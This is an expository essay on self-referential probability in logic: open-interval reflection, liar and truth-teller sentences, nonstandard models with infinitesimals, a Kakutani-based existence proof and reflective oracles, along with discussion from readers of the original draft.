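The "tiny bit" must be smaller than every positive rational number. Suppose that ℙ gave probability 0.3 to "P('G') = 0.29999" and 0.7 to "P('G') = 0.30001". By the closed converse, ℙ(G) would have to be both 0.29999 and 0.30001, and the same problem arises however many digits we add. A physics student who heard about the sentence from one of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that the answer should be like a delta function around 30 per cent, meaning an infinitely narrow spike. This is right on every rational scale, but some of the spike must lie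 below 0.3, because G would have probability 0 if the whole spike sat exactly on 0.3.

The agent with a small margin of error shows where the proportions come from. With a margin of 0.001, she spread her confidence evenly from about 0.2994 to 0.3014, and about 30.04 per cent of that range lies below 0.3. As the margin shrinks, the range closes in on 0.3, but the share below 0.3 approaches 30 per cent. Exact reflection loses this split because it sets the margin to zero, whereas open-interval reflection can keep it if the models contain values that differ from 0.3 by less than any margin we can name.

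### A mixture of two models

Such values exist in nonstandard models of the axioms of arithmetic, which contain all the ordinary whole numbers and also "whole numbers" larger than every ordinary one. If N is one of these larger numbers, 1/N is an *infinitesimal*, a positive number smaller than 1/n for every ordinary whole number n. *Infinitesimally False*, an essay that uses infinitesimals in a theory of truth, describes a similar extension of the real numbers in which every first-order fact about the reals still holds. Ordinary arithmetic therefore applies, and 0.3 − 1/N is less than 0.3 but greater than 0.2999, 0.29999 and every other ordinary rational number below 0.3.

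Take a nonstandard model, let ε be an infinitesimal in it, and interpret the symbol P in two ways:

| Model | Weight | P('G') | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| M₋ | 0.3 | 0.3 − ε | true |
| M₊ | 0.7 | 0.3 + ε | false |

G is true only in M₋, so ℙ(G) = 0.3. Every open interval with rational endpoints that contains 0.3 also contains 0.3 − ε and 0.3 + ε. The statement that P('G') lies in such an interval is therefore true in both models and has probability 1, as open-interval reflection requires. In the earlier attempts, moving P('G') to the correct value in every model changed ℙ(G). Here P('G') is correct to any rational precision in both models, while G is still true in only one of them.

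We could replace M₊ with an ordinary model in which P('G') is exactly 0.3, but we couldn't replace M₋ with one, because its value for P('G') must be below 0.3 and above every rational less than 0.3. Any distribution that satisfies open-interval reflection must therefore place at least 30 per cent of its weight on nonstandard models.

Every number between 0 and 1 in a nonstandard model is infinitesimally close to exactly one ordinary real number, called its standard part. Benja Fallenstein suggested imagining that one of these models describes the real world, and that ℙ(φ) is the standard part of the model's value for P('φ'). *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* credits Fallenstein with the argument that recovers a reflective distribution by taking standard parts. To explain how the real world could be nonstandard, Fallenstein offered the admittedly rough idea that an agent computes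 an endless series of approximations to ℙ, and that a nonstandard value represents the whole series. Approximations to ℙ(G) that rise towards 0.3 without reaching it would then correspond to a value infinitesimally below 0.3.

### All the other sentences

The mixture satisfies the principle only for G. If both models interpret P as 0 for every other sentence, then ¬G has probability 0.7 but P('¬G') is 0. We can change P('¬G') to 0.7 in both models, but this may change the truth values of sentences that mention P('¬G'). Their probabilities would then change too, and P would have to match the new ones.

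No sequence of such repairs can succeed with two models. If the weights are 0.3 and 0.7, every sentence has a probability of 0, 0.3, 0.7 or 1, but the liar with threshold 0.4 must have probability 0.4. Any larger finite number of models also fails, because the weights have only finitely many sums and there is a liar for every rational threshold, each needing a different probability.

An infinite list of models, each with some positive weight, doesn't work either. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, Christiano guessed that no single model could have positive weight, and a reader sketched a proof that uses liars to cut the collection of models into smaller and smaller pieces. The liar with threshold 1/2 has probability 1/2, and so does its negation. If A is either of these sentences, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence D equivalent to "A, and P('D') < 1/4". If ℙ(D) were below 1/4, the second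 part of D would have probability 1, so D would have the same probability as A, which is 1/2. If ℙ(D) were above 1/4, the second part would have probability 0, and so would D. Hence ℙ(D) = 1/4, and D divides the models of A into two pieces of weight 1/4.

We can halve these pieces again with a threshold of 1/8, and so on. Each model belongs to only one piece at each stage, so its weight is at most 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on, which means it must be 0. A distribution that satisfies the principle for all sentences must therefore spread its weight over uncountably many models, much as a uniform distribution spreads it over the points of a line segment. Christiano and his co-authors used a fixed-point theorem to prove that such a distribution exists.

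### Truth-tellers

The liar's probability is forced, but not all self-referential sentences have forced probabilities. A *truth-teller* with threshold p, where 0 < p < 1, is a sentence H that is provably equivalent to "P('H') > p". Campbell-Moore gives an everyday example of a similar sentence. Your perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that only self-doubt can stop you from doing a handstand, and that you will manage it exactly if your confidence that you will is at least 1/2. Unlike Alice's confidence in her promotion, which undermined itself, both confidence and doubt about the handstand support themselves.

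The following table lists what ℙ must assign to each sentence if its probability starts out below, at or above the threshold:

| Assumed probability | Resulting ℙ(G), for the liar | Resulting ℙ(H), for the truth-teller |
|---|---|---|
| below p | 1 | 0 |
| exactly p | not determined | not determined |
| above p | 0 | 1 |

A sentence can have a given probability only if assuming that probability can lead back to the same value. For the liar, this is possible only at p. For the truth-teller H, it is also possible at 0 and 1, so open-interval reflection allows 0, p and 1 when we consider H alone. A single model with P('H') = 0 makes H false, and a single model with P('H') = 1 makes it true. For the middle value, we can give weight p to a model where P('H') is infinitesimally above p, and the remaining weight to one where it is infinitesimally below. The principle does not determine which of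 the three values H has. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* suggests that some truth-tellers might turn out true, others false and others in between.

Ordinary logic can prove a sentence comparable to the truth-teller, one equivalent to its own provability. Löb's theorem says that if a theory proves "if θ is provable, then θ", it also proves θ, and this sentence meets that condition. The post tries to settle truth-tellers by adapting the theorem's proof. The adapted proof uses a sentence L equivalent to "if P('L') > 0, then P('θ') = 1".

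The first part of the adapted proof works. If ℙ(L) is positive, "P('L') > 0" has probability 1, so "P('θ') = 1" must be true in almost all the models, by weight, in which L is true. "P('θ') = 1" then has a positive probability, and by the closed converse ℙ(θ) = 1. This shows that L is true when P is interpreted as ℙ. To continue, we would need this to imply that ℙ(L) is positive. But L is equivalent to "P('L') = 0 or P('θ') = 1", which concerns exact values, and open-interval reflection doesn't guarantee that true statements about exact values have probability 1. If the proof could be completed, it would show that ℙ(θ) = 1 for any sentence θ, including "0 = 1".

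As the probability assumed for the liar rises past the threshold p, the resulting probability falls from 1 to 0, so the two can be equal only at p, where exact reflection rules this out. For the truth-teller, the resulting probability instead rises from 0 to 1, so the two are equal at 0 and at 1, whatever happens at p. Truth-tellers therefore don't contradict exact reflection, which allows them probability 0 or 1, while open-interval reflection also allows p.

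Electronic circuits behave similarly. A NOT gate turns a high voltage into a low one and a low voltage into a high one. One of Yudkowsky's readers recalled connecting a gate's output to its own input and expecting the voltage to oscillate, but it settled somewhere in between. Two NOT gates in a loop reverse the signal twice, so the loop maintains whatever value it already has. Engineers use such loops as memory cells to hold a 0 or a 1. The loops also have a balance point in the middle, but the slightest disturbance tips them to one side.

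## Why both endpoints must be excluded, and why a solution then exists

Open-interval reflection forces the liar's probability to equal its threshold p, and no contradiction follows because p is never an endpoint of an open interval that contains it. In the discussion of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a reader suggested investigating closed intervals, and one of the draft's authors replied, "We tried closed intervals a fair bit, no luck so far." Another reader would have accepted an infinitesimal error, but only after learning that nothing better was possible. A few short proofs settle whether a reflection principle about intervals can include even one endpoint.

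### Intervals that include an endpoint

Replacing (a, b) in the principle with [a, b], [a, b) or (a, b] gives a stronger principle that implies open-interval reflection. For example, if ℙ(φ) is 0.7, applying the stronger principle to the interval from 0.65 to 0.75 makes ℙ certain that P('φ') lies in that interval, and therefore in (0.6, 0.8). Since open-interval reflection still holds, ℙ(G) must still be p if G is the liar with threshold p.

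Closed intervals lead to a contradiction. The interval [p, 1] contains p = ℙ(G), so reflection gives "p ≤ P('G') ≤ 1" probability 1. That statement is incompatible with G, so ℙ(G) = 0, which contradicts p > 0.

Reflection for intervals [a, b) fails in the same way, with [p, 2) in place of [p, 1]. It is the threshold form of exact reflection in different notation, since "at least r" corresponds to [r, 2) and "below r" to [−1, r). Campbell-Moore proves the contradiction in the threshold form.

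The liar G does not refute the principle for (a, b]. When ℙ(G) = p, that principle makes ℙ certain that P('G') is at most p. ℙ can then give probability p to a value infinitesimally below p and the rest to p itself, and G has the right probability. To refute the principle we need a slightly different liar, a sentence K for which the theory proves

K ↔ P('K') ≤ p,

where p is at least 0 and below 1. As with G, open-interval reflection leaves p as the only possible value of ℙ(K). But (−1, p] contains p, so "P('K') ≤ p" has probability 1, and so does K. Since p is below 1, this is a contradiction too.

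Each proof uses a single endpoint, so closing intervals only at a few selected numbers would not make the stronger principles consistent. The liar with threshold 1 rules out even an exception for probability 1, which would require ℙ to be certain that P('φ') = 1 whenever ℙ(φ) = 1. G, the liar sentence, has probability 1, and certainty that P('G') = 1 would reduce that to 0. K with p = 0 rules out the corresponding exception for probability 0. We can safely include only lower endpoints of 0 or less and upper endpoints of 1 or more, which add no information because every probability lies between 0 and 1.

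### Open intervals in both directions

We could also keep the intervals open and strengthen the principle by making it work both ways:

a < ℙ(φ) < b if and only if ℙ(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

Open-interval reflection already gives most of the added direction. By the closed converse, if ℙ is certain that P('φ') lies in (0.6, 0.8), then ℙ(φ) lies in [0.6, 0.8], so only the two endpoints remain to be excluded. A reader of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* thought that coherence would exclude them, but the argument fails there, as someone pointed out in reply. The argument was that if ℙ(φ) lay outside (0.6, 0.8), it would lie in some other open interval that doesn't overlap with this one, and ℙ would be certain of two incompatible statements. But if ℙ(φ) is exactly 0.8, every open interval around it overlaps with (0.6, 0.8).

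No other argument can close this gap, because the two-way principle is inconsistent. The 2013 draft refutes it using the liar with threshold 1, a sentence G equivalent to "P('G') < 1". *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* goes through the proof.

- If ℙ(G) < 1, then "P('G') < 1" has probability 1, so ℙ(G) = 1.
- If ℙ(G) = 1, then "P('G') < 1" has probability 1, so the added direction gives ℙ(G) < 1.

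It is odd that a principle which mentions only open intervals should fail like this. The reason is that the added direction also has consequences when ℙ(φ) is *not* in the interval, and the numbers outside an open interval include its endpoints. For an upper bound b, the two directions amount to the following conditions:

- if ℙ(φ) < b, then "P('φ') < b" has probability 1;
- if ℙ(φ) ≥ b, then "P('φ') ≥ b" has a positive probability.

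So ℙ must treat a sentence with probability exactly b differently from one with probability slightly below b. Exact reflection was inconsistent because it required the same perfect discrimination.

The conditions also explain why the draft used the threshold 1. As shown earlier, the liar with threshold p refutes any principle that guarantees both a probability above 1 − p for "P('G') ≥ p" when that is true and a probability of at least p for "P('G') < p" when that is true. For p = 1, the first probability must be positive and the second must be 1, which is exactly what the two-way principle guarantees. For p = 0.3, the first must be above 0.7, and a merely positive probability may fall short of that.

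Open intervals therefore work in the direction from ℙ(φ) to certainty about P('φ'), and closed intervals work in the opposite direction. One participant in the online discussion said that ℙ accepts slightly too many strict inequalities and slightly too few non-strict ones, which is why the two can be consistent with each other. Christiano would have preferred exact statements as well, but he thought the loss was modest. He said that when he writes code, he never relies on exact comparisons between floating-point numbers, which computers round.

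### Filling in the step

A graph shows what these principles have in common. If ℙ is certain that P('G') = x, the resulting probability of G drops from 1 to 0 at x = p and never equals x. On the graph, the diagonal y = x passes through the gap between the two levels at (p, p).

Open-interval reflection changes the graph only at x = p, where it allows G any probability from 0 to 1. This adds a vertical line connecting the upper level to the lower one, and the diagonal must cross that line at height p.

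Each failed principle removes part of this vertical line. The table gives the heights that remain at x = p for the liar G, equivalent to "P('G') < p", and for K, equivalent to "P('K') ≤ p".

| Principle | Heights left for G | Heights left for K |
|---|---|---|
| Open intervals | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| [a, b] | only 0 | only 1 |
| [a, b) | only 0 | 0 to 1 |
| (a, b] | 0 to 1 | only 1 |
| Open intervals, both directions | 0 to 1, without 1 | 0 to 1, without 0 |

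The two-way principle removes only one endpoint of the line. This is harmless if the diagonal crosses the line elsewhere, but for G with p = 1 and for K with p = 0, the crossing would be at the missing endpoint, so the two do not intersect.

The same repair works for computer programs that ask about their own output. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers an oracle, an imaginary device that programs can consult. A program gives the oracle the code of some program M and a number p. The oracle must answer 1 if M outputs 1 with probability above p, and 0 if that probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. Suppose a program asks the oracle about itself, with p = 0.5, and outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle had to answer 1 in the case of equality, no behaviour of the program would be consistent. With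 random answers, the oracle can answer 1 half the time, so the program also outputs 1 half the time. For p = 0.3, the oracle would have to answer 1 with probability 0.7, and the program would output 1 with probability 0.3. These are the probabilities of "P('G') ≥ 0.3" and of G, respectively.

Fallenstein and colleagues use such oracles to model players who predict each other. In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. A player's best choice switches between heads and tails when the opponent's probability of heads passes 1/2. At exactly 1/2, every mixture of heads and tails is equally good, and the game's only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads with probability 1/2.

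Another possible response is to keep steps out of the language altogether. *Infinitesimally False* discusses a logic in which truth values can be any real numbers from 0 to 1 and every sentence's value depends continuously on the values of its parts. The graph for the liar then has no gap, so it must cross the diagonal. But the language can't contain an exact test for the value 0, since "This sentence has truth value 0" would bring the step back. It can only contain continuous approximations to that test, though these can be as close as we like. A language with the symbol P, however, does contain the exact test "P('G') < p", and ℙ assigns that sentence a probability strictly between 0 and 1 when ℙ(G) is exactly p.

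### The existence theorem

The main theorem of the 2013 draft shows that the principle can hold for all sentences at once, not just the one in the graph. Let T be a consistent theory with enough arithmetic, and suppose that its axioms don't contain P. Then there is a coherent distribution ℙ over the sentences of the language with P that gives probability 1 to the axioms of T and satisfies open-interval reflection for every sentence in that language.

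The proof generalizes the crossing argument. Let ℙ be any coherent distribution that gives the axioms of T probability 1, whether or not it satisfies the principle. As before, list every open-interval statement "a < P('φ') < b" that is true of ℙ. Let F(ℙ) be the set of all coherent distributions Q that give probability 1 to the axioms of T and to every statement on this list.

The distributions in F(ℙ) can be very different from ℙ. If G is the liar with threshold 0.3 and ℙ(G) = 0.1, then "P('G') < 0.3" follows from the list, so every Q in F(ℙ) has Q(G) = 1. We are looking for a ℙ that belongs to its own set F(ℙ), because such a distribution satisfies open-interval reflection.

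Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a ℙ exists if F has three properties. (The theorem also requires the collection of all the candidate distributions to be non-empty, convex and compact, which it is.)

*Each set F(ℙ) is non-empty.* Any finite part of the list concerns only finitely many sentences φ. For each φ, the intervals given all contain ℙ(φ), so they overlap in an open interval, which contains a rational number. T has no axioms about P, so we can take any model of T and give each P('φ') such a rational value. Any finite part of the list is therefore consistent with T. A proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many statements, so the whole list is also consistent with T, and some model satisfies both. The distribution that puts all its weight on this model belongs to F(ℙ).

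*Each set F(ℙ) is convex.* Any weighted average of two distributions in F(ℙ) is also in F(ℙ), because an average of two coherent distributions is coherent, and if both give a statement probability 1, so does their average.

*F has a closed graph.* Suppose that distributions ℙ₁, ℙ₂, ℙ₃, … converge to ℙ, meaning that the probability of each sentence converges. Suppose also that Q₁, Q₂, Q₃, … converge to Q and that each Qₙ belongs to F(ℙₙ). Then Q belongs to F(ℙ). For any statement "a < P('φ') < b" on the list for ℙ, the number ℙ(φ) lies strictly between a and b. Since the numbers ℙₙ(φ) converge to ℙ(φ), they also lie between a and b from some n onwards. From then on, Qₙ gives the statement probability 1, so its limit Q does too.

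Only the third property needs open intervals. Because there are infinitely many sentences, the proof in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* requires an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, which appears in a textbook by Charalambos Aliprantis and Kim Border.

### What closed intervals break

With closed intervals, the sets F(ℙ) are still non-empty and convex, by the same arguments, but F no longer has a closed graph. Let G be the liar with threshold p, and choose distributions ℙₙ with ℙₙ(G) = p − 1/n that converge to some ℙ. Then ℙ(G) = p. The interval [p, 1] contains p but none of the numbers p − 1/n, so the statement that G's probability lies in [p, 1] is on the list for ℙ but not on the list for any ℙₙ.

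Under the closed principle, each Qₙ must assign probability 1 to "P('G') = p − 1/n", and therefore probability 0 to "P('G') ≥ p". Some subsequence of the Qₙ converges, and its limit Q also assigns probability 0 to "P('G') ≥ p". But every member of F(ℙ) must assign that sentence probability 1, so Q is not in F(ℙ).

This limit also shows where the infinitesimals come from. Q assigns probability 1 to P('G') being below p. For every positive whole number k, it also assigns probability 1 to P('G') being above p − 1/k, because every Qₙ with n greater than k does. So under Q, P('G') is infinitesimally below p with probability 1, although each Qₙ assigns probability 1 to an ordinary rational value. Approaching p from above gives a distribution under which P('G') is infinitesimally above p with probability 1. Because F has a closed graph when the intervals are open, F(ℙ) must contain both limits,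 which give G probabilities 1 and 0 respectively. F(ℙ) is also convex, so it contains all their weighted averages, which fill in the rest of the vertical line. The average with weight p on the first limit gives G probability p, as the mixture of M₋ and M₊ does.

The two-way principle also prevents the graph from being closed, but for a different reason. It requires Q to give every open-interval statement that is false of ℙ a probability below 1, and a sequence of probabilities below 1 can converge to 1, so the limit can violate the requirement.

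We need open intervals only for sentences that contain P. For all other sentences, we can keep closed intervals if we choose their probabilities in advance and search only among distributions that agree with the choice. The probability of such a sentence then can't vary along a sequence such as p − 1/n, so F keeps its closed graph even if we require exact knowledge of these probabilities.

### More than one solution

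Kakutani's theorem guarantees at least one solution, but there are many. Let H be the truth-teller with threshold 1/2, which is equivalent to "P('H') > 1/2". If ℙ(H) = 1, this statement follows from the list for ℙ, so every Q in F(ℙ) also has Q(H) = 1. We can therefore repeat the proof using only distributions that give H probability 1, and obtain a solution with ℙ(H) = 1. The same method gives a solution with ℙ(H) = 0, so both values are possible even when the distribution must satisfy the principle for every sentence.

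An average of these two solutions is not a solution. With equal weights, H has probability 1/2, but the averaged distribution is certain that P('H') is either below 0.1 or above 0.9. The set of solutions is therefore not convex. The proof uses the convexity of each set F(ℙ), where the list of statements is fixed.

### Axioms that mention P

The condition that T has no axioms about P is restrictive. Peano arithmetic has an induction axiom for every formula: if the formula holds for 0, and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, then it holds for every number. When we add P to the language, we would like induction for the new formulas too, but the theorem as stated doesn't supply it. A reader who raised the same problem for set theory suggested a weaker condition, that T be consistent with the list for every coherent distribution. One of the authors was doubtful at first but later agreed that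 this would probably work.

Arithmetic with the additional induction axioms meets the weaker condition. Induction holds for every property of the ordinary whole numbers, so we can interpret P there in whatever way satisfies a given finite part of a list. Some other axioms about P fail the condition. One example is an axiom for a set S such that "x is in S" always has the same probability as "x is not in x". If we take S for x, "S is in S" must have probability 1/2. Any coherent distribution that gives this sentence another probability has a list that contradicts the axiom.

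### The triviality objection

The first posted version omitted a prime mark, which restricted the reflection principle to sentences without P. This led a reader to object that the theorem was trivial and might "sneakily introduce a meta-language". Both complaints were right about the theorem as printed. Given any model of T, we can let ℙ(φ) be 1 if φ is true in the model and 0 if it is false, and interpret P('φ') as the same number for every φ that doesn't contain P. These sentences have their truth values before we interpret P, so the definition isn't circular. P is then a truth predicate for the language without P, and the language with P is the next level of Tarski's hierarchy.

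The reader noticed that the restriction also undermined the draft's refutation of the two-way principle. That proof uses a sentence G that contains P, so a principle restricted to sentences without P doesn't apply to it. With the prime mark restored, the principle covers G. It also rules out the trivial solution, because the liar with threshold 0.5 can have neither probability 0 nor probability 1, so no distribution with only those two values satisfies the principle.

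The complaint about a metalanguage is partly right, because we still describe ℙ and state open-interval reflection from outside the language. But unlike a truth predicate in Tarski's hierarchy, P applies to every sentence of its own language, including those that contain P, and its values are right to within any rational margin. The theorem also doesn't provide the formula defining ℙ that the reader wanted, because P is a new symbol, not an abbreviation for an arithmetic formula.

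### Existence without a construction

The proof also does not construct ℙ. Starting with any distribution and repeatedly replacing it with a member of its set F(ℙ) can fail to converge. For the liar with threshold 0.3, the sentence's probability usually alternates between 1 and 0.

Campbell-Moore studies a gentler procedure, extending work by the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb. At each stage, a sentence's new probability is the proportion of the stages so far at which it was true. Suppose the liar G with threshold 0.3 is true at the first stage. The proportion is then 1, so G is false at the second stage, and it stays false until the proportion falls to 1/4. G is then true at the fifth stage, which raises the proportion to 2/5. After ten stages G has been true three times, and the proportion eventually converges to 0.3. But a probability of exactly 0.3 makes G false, so the revisions continue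 beyond the limit, through infinitely many further stages. Campbell-Moore acknowledges that singling out any one stage as correct is problematic.

No method could compute ℙ in any case, as *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* explains. Suppose a program could compute the probability of every sentence to any desired precision, for some coherent distribution over Peano arithmetic. We could run it on each sentence until its approximation ruled out either 0 or 1. Theorems have probability 1 and their negations have probability 0, so the program could only rule out 0 for a theorem and 1 for the negation of a theorem. We could then use it to sort all sentences into two groups, with every theorem in one and every refutable sentence in the other, which a known result of logic shows no program can do.

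This argument uses only coherence, so open-interval reflection isn't what makes ℙ uncomputable. A reader of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* asked whether ℙ might become computable if it needed slightly less than certainty about its own probabilities. It would not, because no program can even give every theorem of Peano arithmetic a probability above 1/2 and every refutable sentence one below 1/2. With an oracle for the halting problem, which reveals whether any given program eventually stops, a computation can produce a distribution that satisfies open-interval reflection. The formula that describes this computation can then replace the symbol P.

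## False beliefs about exact values

Every distribution that satisfies open-interval reflection gives probability 1 to some sentences that are false when we read P as ℙ. The liar with threshold 0.3 is not one of them, since its probability is 0.3. To find them, we have to look at the extreme values, 0 and 1.

### Certain of being uncertain

Let G be the liar with threshold 1, so the theory proves G ↔ P('G') < 1. A liar's probability must equal its threshold, so ℙ(G) = 1. The equivalent sentence "P('G') < 1" therefore also has probability 1, even though G's probability is not below 1.

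In the online discussion of the 2013 draft, Stuart Armstrong objected that the distribution gives a falsehood probability 1. If P stands for ℙ, then G is false, because ℙ(G) is not below 1. He suspected that worse might follow. If the formal system could copy our proof that ℙ(G) = 1 and derive "P('G') = 1", it could refute G, and ¬G would be a theorem with probability 0.

Christiano accepted the first point and rejected the second. He replied that ℙ can be wrong about itself by an infinitesimal amount, so it can be wrong about whether G's probability is exactly 1 or slightly less. The system can't copy our proof, because the proof relies on open-interval reflection as a general principle. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle* proves that ℙ assigns probability 0 to the conjunction of that principle and ℙ's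 own coherence.

Armstrong then asked how we know that the true open-interval statements don't cause a contradiction of their own. Fallenstein answered that the existence theorem already rules this out. ℙ gives probability 1 to the axioms and to every statement on its list. If these contradicted each other, no model would satisfy them all, so ℙ could not give them all probability 1.

Christiano also remarked that ℙ(G) is a real number between 0 and 1, so it matters little if every statement of its exact value has probability 0. If we pick a number uniformly at random from that range, each exact value has probability 0, including the one we get. The statement that the number differs from that value had probability 1 and is false. We cannot tell in advance which of these statements will be false for the random number, but for G we can name the false sentence beforehand, and every distribution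 that satisfies the principle assigns it probability 1.

Cieśliński and colleagues use the same kind of sentence, a G which states that G does not have probability 1, to show that one cannot add the axiom "if φ has probability 1, then it has probability 1 that φ has probability 1". Suppose G had probability 1. By the axiom, "G has probability 1" would also have probability 1. That sentence is equivalent to ¬G, so G and ¬G would both have probability 1, which is impossible. Hence G does not have probability 1. But this proves G, and theorems have probability 1, so we have a contradiction. Under open-interval reflection, the argument fails at the step that uses the axiom, because ℙ(G) = 1 but "P('G') = 1" has probability 0.

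### A true sentence with probability 0

The opposite error occurs at the other end of the scale. Let Z be a sentence for which the theory proves

Z ↔ P('Z') = 0.

If ℙ(Z) were positive, some positive rational r would lie below it, and open-interval reflection would give "P('Z') > r" probability 1. That sentence is incompatible with Z, so Z would have probability 0, a contradiction. Therefore ℙ(Z) = 0.

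Z has probability 0 and is equivalent to "P('Z') = 0", so that sentence also has probability 0. ℙ therefore assigns probability 1 to "P('Z') ≠ 0", although ℙ(Z) is 0. For every positive whole number n, the interval (−1/n, 1/n) contains ℙ(Z), so by open-interval reflection ℙ also assigns probability 1 to "P('Z') < 1/n".

| Statement | True if P is read as ℙ? | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| P('G') > 0.999 | yes | 1 |
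| P('G') < 1 | no | 1 |
| P('G') = 1 | yes | 0 |
| P('Z') < 0.001 | yes | 1 |
| P('Z') > 0 | no | 1 |
| P('Z') = 0 | yes | 0 |

A single model can produce all these probabilities. Let ε be an infinitesimal, and interpret P('G') as 1 − ε and P('Z') as ε. Then G is true and Z is false.

### The models that carry the weight

The liar with threshold 0.3 forced at least 30 per cent of the weight onto nonstandard models, and the liar with threshold 1 forces all of it onto them. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* gives the proof, which it credits to Fallenstein. For each n = 1, 2, 3, …, the models in which P('G') lies strictly between 1 − 1/n and 1 have a total weight of 1. Weights on models are countably additive, so the models that satisfy this condition for every n also have a total weight of 1. In those models P('G') is below 1 but above every ordinary rational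 number less than 1, so they must contain infinitesimals.

We can prove that nonstandard models exist by adding a new name c to the language of arithmetic, with the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. Any finite set of these axioms holds in the ordinary whole numbers if c is large enough. A proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many of them, so there is no such proof, and the axioms together have a model. In that model c is larger than every ordinary number, so 1/c is an infinitesimal. Otherwise c behaves like any other whole number. It is odd or even, there is a number just before it, and we can divide by it. No formula of arithmetic can separate the ordinary numbers from the rest. Such a formula would hold for 0, and for n + 1 whenever it held for n, so by induction it would hold for c too.

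As a result, ℙ can be certain of each statement "P('G') > 1 − 1/n" separately, yet assign probability 0 to the sentence "for every positive whole number n, P('G') > 1 − 1/n". This is because ℙ is certain that P('G') is below 1, and ordinary arithmetic proves that any number below 1 is at most 1 − 1/n for some n. So ℙ is certain that P('G') ≤ 1 − 1/n for some n, but for each particular n we can name, it is certain that P('G') > 1 − 1/n. Logicians call a set of beliefs like this ω-inconsistent. It contains no contradiction, but no model with only the ordinary whole numbers can make all of it true.

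The nonstandard models can be eliminated by giving up countable additivity. The same post constructs a weighting of standard models that is only finitely additive, meaning that weights add up correctly for any finite number of separate sets of models. The standard models in which a sentence φ is true have a total weight of ℙ(φ). (Here P is a relation that places each sentence's value between rational bounds, so the value can be any real number.) This resembles choosing a whole number "at random" so that every particular number has probability 0. The chosen number is then certain to be above any given bound, although no whole number is above all of them.

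But the weighting gives every sentence the same probability as before, so ℙ still assigns probability 1 to "P('G') < 1". The false belief comes from these probabilities, however we spread weight over models.

*Infinitesimally False* describes a similar case in a theory of truth with degrees between 0 and 1. In its logic, repeating a sentence in a conjunction can lower the value. If R falls short of 1 by δ, "R and R" falls short by 2δ, and longer conjunctions fall further, to a minimum of 0. Greg Restall constructed a sentence R that amounts to "one of the conjunctions R, R and R, R and R and R, … is false". If R has value 1, so do all the conjunctions, which would give R value 0. If R falls short of 1 by any positive real amount, a long enough conjunction has value 0, which would give R value 1. The essay proposes that R falls short by an infinitesimal and that the list of conjunctions has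 a nonstandard length N, which gives R the value 1 − 1/(N + 1). The paradoxical sentence itself therefore has an infinitesimally imperfect value, whereas in Christiano's framework ℙ(G) is exactly 1 and only the symbol P takes the imperfect value.

### The nearest ordinary number

There are countably many true open-interval statements about ℙ, and each has probability 1, so the models in which all of them are true have a total weight of 1. In each of these models, for every sentence φ, P('φ') lies in every rational interval around ℙ(φ). Its standard part, the ordinary real number infinitely close to it, is therefore ℙ(φ). P('φ') can differ between these models only in its infinitesimal remainder.

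On this reading, "ℙ knows its own probabilities" means that ℙ is certain about a quantity that gives the right answer after rounding. "P('G') < 1" is then a correct belief about the unrounded quantity, and is false only if we take P to name ℙ exactly.

This makes Armstrong's example less alarming, but a problem remains. The purpose of adding P to the language was to let ℙ refer to its own probabilities, and on this reading P refers to different values very close to them. The language of arithmetic can't express the correction "G's probability, rounded to the nearest ordinary number, is 1" either, because no formula of arithmetic defines the ordinary numbers.

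Rounding can also produce a distribution. Suppose a consistent theory has a symbol for a coherent distribution that satisfies the reflection condition. In a model of this theory, the symbol's values may be nonstandard, but their standard parts form an actual distribution that is also coherent and satisfies the condition. Additivity is preserved because the standard part of a sum is the sum of the standard parts. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* uses this step and has to handle values like P('Z'). A program for locating an infinitesimal value might output the intervals (0, 1/2), (0, 1/3), (0, 1/4) and so on. Each interval contains the value, but no ordinary number lies in all of them, and the right answer, 0, lies in none. Slightly wider intervals solve the problem.

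Rounding also explains why reflection uses open intervals in one direction and closed intervals in the other. If a number's standard part is strictly below a rational b, so is the number itself. But a number strictly below b can round to exactly b, as 1 − ε rounds to 1. "Less than" therefore weakens to "at most" when we pass from ℙ to P.

### Too many strict inequalities

Abram Demski worried that the reflection principle is an implication in only one direction, and he compared it to theories of truth. The natural rule for a truth predicate is that A holds if and only if "A is true" holds, but many consistent theories keep only one direction of this rule. Theories that keep only the step from A to "A is true" tend to have gluts, meaning that they count too many sentences as true, including some sentences together with their negations. Theories that keep only the step from "A is true" to A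 tend to have gaps, where neither a sentence nor its negation counts as true. Open-interval reflection goes from a fact about ℙ to a belief about P, so to Demski it looked like a theory with gluts. He thought we could learn very little from such a theory without some form of converse.

After Christiano supplied the closed converse, Demski restated his worry more exactly, saying that the system asserts more strict inequalities than are true. When it concludes that one of its probabilities is greater than some number, we should read "greater than or equal to". Christiano agreed and added that the system asserts too few weak inequalities. One can make arbitrarily precise statements about P, such as that a probability is within 0.00001 of 0.7, but not exact ones.

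For any sentence φ, ℙ can be wrong about how P('φ') compares with a rational number only if that number is ℙ(φ) itself. If ℙ(φ) is irrational, ℙ is therefore right about all such comparisons. Since ℙ is coherent, it also never gives probability 1 to both a sentence and its negation, unlike a theory with gluts, which accepts both for some sentences.

Some distributions satisfy open-interval reflection and also assign probability 1 to the statement that P is coherent, according to *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle*. Such a distribution assigns probability 1 to P('G') + P('¬G') = 1, although its beliefs about the exact value of each term are false.

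### Which uses need an exact comparison

Most decisions don't require an exact probability. If payoffs are bounded, an infinitesimal error in a probability changes an expected payoff by an infinitesimal amount. That can reverse a choice only when the two options' expected payoffs are equal or infinitesimally close. The players that Fallenstein and colleagues describe rely on this, since their oracle answers at random only when a player is indifferent between the actions.

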